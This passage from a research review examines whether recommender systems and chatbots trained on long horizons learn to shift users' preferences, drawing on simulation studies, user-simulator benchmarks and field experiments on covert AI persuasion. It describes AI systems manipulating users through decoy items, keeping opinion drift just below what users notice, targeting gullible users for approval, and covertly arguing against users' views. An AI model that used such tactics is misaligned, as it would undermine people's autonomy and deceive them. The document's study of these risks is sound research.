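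Krueger and colleagues varied the rules of their news simulation. One number, α₁, sets how fast a user type's loyalty responds to the articles it sees. Another, α₂, sets how fast its interest grows in the topic at the top of the page. In the main experiments, α₁ was 0.03 and α₂ was 0.003.

With these values, the mix of users who visit can change much faster than any user's interests. Suppose a user type has an interest of 0.5 in the articles it sees. Its loyalty rises by 0.015 per visit, so after about 46 visits it is twice as likely to visit as a type that started with the same loyalty and hasn't changed. If the site kept showing it a topic it had no interest in, its interests would take about 290 visits to turn by 45 degrees.

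Krueger and colleagues report that their results stay qualitatively the same as long as α₁ is larger than α₂ and the user types start out about equally common. They conjecture that the rates matter because a recommender's old predictions still work for the remaining users when its audience narrows, but become wrong when users' interests change. Interests may therefore have to change slowly for the outer loop to benefit from shifting them. They don't explain why the starting mix of users matters, but if one type already dominates, driving away the others would hardly improve accuracy.

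The condition on the rates seems realistic, since people can leave a site within a day but seldom change their interests that fast. An evenly mixed audience is less realistic for an established platform, which has already selected its users, so the extra shift that Krueger and colleagues found is better evidence about new sites than established ones.

A finding is more convincing if it appears in several simulators. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) tested recommendation algorithms in four simulators, two with hand-written rules and two learned from data. Before receiving any recommendations, each simulated user scored every document separately to record their original preferences. The researchers counted it as manipulation if users then clicked more documents but a smaller share of their clicks went to documents they had originally favoured.

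Algorithms that got more clicks also tended to manipulate more, both when they recommended a list at once and when they recommended items in sequence. Algorithms also manipulated more when they were trained on data from a more manipulative recommender, and this effect was stronger for more powerful algorithms. A comparison of two horizons could therefore give different results on two datasets, even with the same algorithms and users.

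One of the strategies works within a single list. People are more likely to choose a document if they have already seen similar but worse ones (decoys) beside it, and an algorithm that arranged the whole list at once exploited this. A myopic recommender could learn to do the same, because the decoys and the click occur in the same step.

### Whether the model of the user is right

The operators of a real platform don't know the rules their users follow, so they would have to learn them from records of what the platform showed people and what they picked. Carroll and colleagues tried this by generating 10,000 sessions with their simulated users and training a neural network on 7,500 of them. The network estimates a user's preferences from the session so far, and an assumed choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the user's next pick. Training improves the match between the predicted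 and actual picks. The network can learn how preferences change, but the designers have to specify how preferences lead to choices.

Assuming the wrong choice rule can distort the inferred preferences. Suppose a slate is centred on 180°, with each item's share proportional to $e^{\cos(x-180^\circ)}$, and users' picks average 135°. The inferred preference depends on β, the reliability with which users pick what they like. It is 90° if β is 1 and about 125° if β is 4. We can't tell which β is right from the average pick alone. However, users with β = 4 would make more tightly clustered picks, so a designer could detect the error by checking the spread of the predicted picks as well as their average.

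This agrees with what Carroll and colleagues found when they gave the network incorrect values of β. With moderate errors, the network still estimated preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used the users' true rules. Larger errors made the estimates worse, but they also made the network worse at predicting picks, which a platform could observe.

This test is encouraging but narrow. The wrong rule used the same formula as the true one, with different numbers. Someone who clicks on an article because it enrages them doesn't fit that formula at any value of β. Carroll and colleagues also used the wrong rule only to estimate preferences, not to train recommenders, so the test doesn't show whether such an error could change which horizon causes more shift.

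The researchers trained long-horizon recommenders inside the learned simulator, using the correct choice rule. The table below shows the sum of the same three engagement scores as in the main experiment, calculated once from the true rules and once from the learned model.

| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Sum estimated by the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on the true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
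| Penalized, trained on the true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalized, trained in the learned simulator | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained in the learned simulator | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized recommender beats the unpenalized one in every comparison. Training in the learned simulator reduced the penalized recommender's true sum by only 3%, compared with almost half for the unpenalized one. Carroll and colleagues take this as initial evidence that a platform could penalize preference shifts without observing preferences directly.

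The learned model's errors were largest for the unpenalized recommenders, where accuracy matters most. It estimated the penalized recommenders' sums to within 8%, but its estimate for the unpenalized recommender trained in simulation was more than twice the true value. For the unpenalized recommender trained on the true users, the items users picked had a true score of −1.09 under the preferences those users would have developed with a random recommender. The model estimated this score at 2.05, so it predicted that users would have liked items they would have disliked.

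The training data probably explain much of this. In half the sessions, the recommender picked at random among many kinds of slate. In the other half, it showed evenly mixed content 80% of the time. A sustained push toward one part of the circle would have been rare in these data, so the model had to extrapolate to predict its effects. A real platform's records contain even less random variation.

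The table doesn't include a myopic recommender. In the main experiment, the myopic policy's true sum was 9.69, about 3.4 points above the long-horizon policy's 6.33. The learned model overestimated the two unpenalized long-horizon policies by 2.6 and 3.8 points, which is about as large as that gap. Even if it had scored the myopic policy perfectly, the estimated gap would have shrunk from 3.4 points to 0.8. The benefit of the penalty was large enough to detect despite errors of this size, but the benefit of myopia might not have been.

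### Users who push back

Most of the simulated users in these experiments take whatever the recommender gives them. They may lose interest or leave, but they don't notice that it is changing them and decide to resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who do. A user who clicks on a recommendation u moves from opinion $x_{k-1}$ to

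$$x_k = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)u,$$

where $x_0$ is the user's original opinion. (Here α and β are weights and have nothing to do with the quantities above.) A user who ignores the recommendation drifts back toward $x_0$.

Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, and a site keeps recommending articles in favour of a policy (u = 1) to someone who firmly opposes it ($x_0$ = −1). If this person always clicks, their opinion settles at 0.25, which is mild support. If they gradually stop clicking, their opinion returns to −1. If they instead cut back only when their opinion has moved further than they are willing to accept, with a tolerance of 0.3, it ends up between −1 and −0.7 and they still read some of the articles.

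Resistance works this well partly because, with the model's numbers, each recommendation a user doesn't click undoes 60% of the drift so far. If opinions stayed where the last article had left them, clicking less would only slow the drift. The model also assumes that people know what they originally thought and want to keep thinking it.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh don't compare recommenders with different horizons, but such users could change the comparison. Pushing someone past their tolerance would lose future clicks, which training would penalize in a long-horizon recommender but not in a myopic one. As in the clickbait example, the long-horizon policy could then manipulate users less. But it could also learn to keep every user's drift just below the point at which they notice.

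Experiments provide evidence that people adjust their behaviour to an algorithm. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a naive user as one who does whatever is best at the moment, and a strategic user as one who also considers how each action will affect later recommendations. For instance, a strategic listener might skip a song they enjoy to avoid getting ten more like it. Naive and strategic users differ in the same way as myopic and long-horizon policies.

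To test for this, researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people. Participants first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, they read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes. Half had been told to expect personalized recommendations at the end. The researchers controlled which songs people heard, so they could separate the effect of people's beliefs about the algorithm from the effect of its recommendations.

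Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. Expecting personalized recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants described doing something similar on real platforms. Some keep several accounts for different moods, and others ignore content they like so that the platform won't show them too much of it.

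Any simulator that learns preferences from clicks can mistake a strategic choice for a change of taste. In Carroll and colleagues' choice rule, a pick depends only on the slate and the user's current preferences. Their users form expectations about future slates, but they never pick an item to influence what comes next. If a real listener stopped playing songs they enjoyed in order to get different recommendations, a model with this rule would record a change of taste, and the recommender would appear to have changed preferences that had stayed the same.

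The opposite error is also possible, since someone's likes could stay the same while their tastes changed. The experiment by Cen and colleagues shows that people act strategically, but it doesn't measure how well this protects them from unwanted influence.

### Language models playing people

In the chatbot experiments, a language model plays the user. This avoids the need for a formula for human choices, but the model's behaviour also reflects its training. Developers train chat models to be helpful and clear, whereas real users can be vague, impatient or uncooperative.

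In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) show how much results can depend on the simulated users. They measured how often an AI agent based on GPT-5.5 completed tasks for different kinds of user on τ-bench, a test in which the agent uses software tools to handle a user's request.

| Who plays the user | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Real people | 63.6% |
| Three leading chat models | 82.4–84.4% |
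| Two small models without chat training | 47.6% and 48.7% |

The three chat models give results within two percentage points of each other, and all the results are about 20 points too high. Repeating an experiment with a different chat model as the user is therefore a weak check, because the models can share the same bias.

The direction of the error is harder to predict for manipulation than for task success. A cooperative simulated user may be too willing to accept a chatbot's false claim. But a model trained to avoid giving harmful advice may, when playing a user, rate such advice lower than a real person who wanted encouragement would.

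Instructions can add to the distortion. Phan and colleagues describe earlier work on the RealUserSim benchmark, whose developers found that models exaggerate hand-written descriptions of how a user should behave, some more than others. In the thumbs-up experiments, Williams and colleagues described some simulated users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and a model given such a description might act more gullible than almost any real person. It would still be true that a chatbot can learn through training to find and target such users, but the rate of harmful replies in the experiments would be weak evidence of the rate among real users.

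Users' patience matters particularly when comparing horizons. Suppose 20% of the remaining real users give up after each turn. A rating ten turns away then has only about an 11% chance of arriving, which reduces its expected value as much as a discount factor of 0.8 would. A simulator whose users always stay to the end therefore makes slow strategies look more rewarding than they are. However, if users can leave, a long-horizon chatbot also has an incentive to influence them to keep talking.

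Phan and colleagues offer a more realistic simulator. They trained a model on human conversations, including some in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. They also trained it to reproduce 13 common behaviours, such as changing the requirements midway or failing to answer a clarifying question. On τ-bench, the success rates with simulators built to imitate users, including this one, were within 10.3 points of the rate with real people. With general-purpose models as the simulated users, the difference was at least 14.9 points.

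Agents trained with their simulator also outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, across nine other simulated users. This is useful evidence of robustness, but those nine users were also language models. Even if a simulator makes tasks about as difficult as real people do, it may be much easier or harder to deceive. To calibrate a simulator for studying manipulation, researchers would need to compare how often real and simulated users accept the same misleading replies. Liang and colleagues made some progress toward this by testing the trained chatbots from their shopping experiment on 200 people.

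### Slow influence on real people

Long-horizon training could reward a kind of influence that myopic training would not, in which many small nudges change someone over weeks. The best available test of whether such nudges work on real people comes from a field experiment with 3,160 participants. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

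- The first used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The second used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.04 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's starting opinions. The covert effect could therefore be zero or a few times larger than the estimate, but still far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

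The effect may have been weak because the topic seldom came up, the covert arguments were too mild, or their effects wore off. The last possibility is especially important for the simulations. In the news simulation, interest in a topic falls only when the site shows other topics, and in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarized users never become less polarized, so small nudges can add up for as long as the recommender keeps running.

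Persuasion partly fades in real people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If each month leaves 40% of the previous month's effect, and nudges of equal size arrive every week, about 81% of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next. The total then levels off at a little over five times the effect of a single nudge, however long the nudges continue. But if the 40% that remains after the first month is permanent, the total keeps growing, at 40% of the rate it would have without fading.

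The incentive to manipulate can also disappear if the effects of manipulation fade. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, provoking a strong-left user at the start increases the recommender's total reward if it raises the user's click rate on left-wing articles by more than about 2.6%, because the increase lasts. If a fifth of the remaining increase wore off after each recommendation, the initial increase would have to be about 15%. A long-horizon learner might then avoid provoking the user, as a myopic one would.

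The eight-week experiment is a limited test of what long-horizon training would do. The researchers told the chatbot what to argue, whereas a trained policy could search for whatever worked. The chatbot also argued against people's existing views, which is probably harder than strengthening views they already lean toward. A news feed selects everything a person sees in it, while this chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. Opinions on economic policy may also be more stable than tastes in music or video.

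Even so, the result should make us less confident in simulations where covert nudges accumulate easily. It also shows how strongly a single conversation can influence people, and training that is myopic across conversations would still reward this kind of influence.

Other research finds large effects from single conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the study covered nearly 20,000 conversations, and the AI systems moved people's views about five points more than the experts did. Tadepalli argues that this ability has not led to persuasion outside experiments. Velez and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. But a lack of visible cases is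 weaker evidence against slow influence, which could go unnoticed without a comparison group.

### Tests on live platforms

A live recommender has real users, so its designers don't need to assume anything about how people change, but they still have to measure it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that no one had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They cite earlier evidence that recommendations can affect preferences, including a 2013 study of anchoring by Adomavicius and colleagues. Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to move toward a number they have just seen, and a recommender doesn't need a long horizon to influence people this way.

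The live YouTube tests mentioned earlier did not isolate the discount factor or measure preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, which describes those tests, reinforcement learning's successes depend on accurate simulators. A long-horizon recommender may therefore fail to influence real users because it was trained on unrealistic simulated ones.

A direct test would randomly assign users to two recommenders that differ only in their discount factor. The platform would survey both groups' preferences before the trial, at the end and some months later. It should ask these questions outside the feed, since strategic users may give misleading clicks. A third group with a chronological feed would help show how preferences change without personalized recommendations.

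The test would also need about 13,600 people in each of the two main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.034 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Adjusting for people's initial answers would reduce this number. A large platform could easily find that many users, but outside researchers would struggle without its cooperation. The platform would have to get people's informed consent to a recommender that might change what they want, without telling them so much that they behaved differently.
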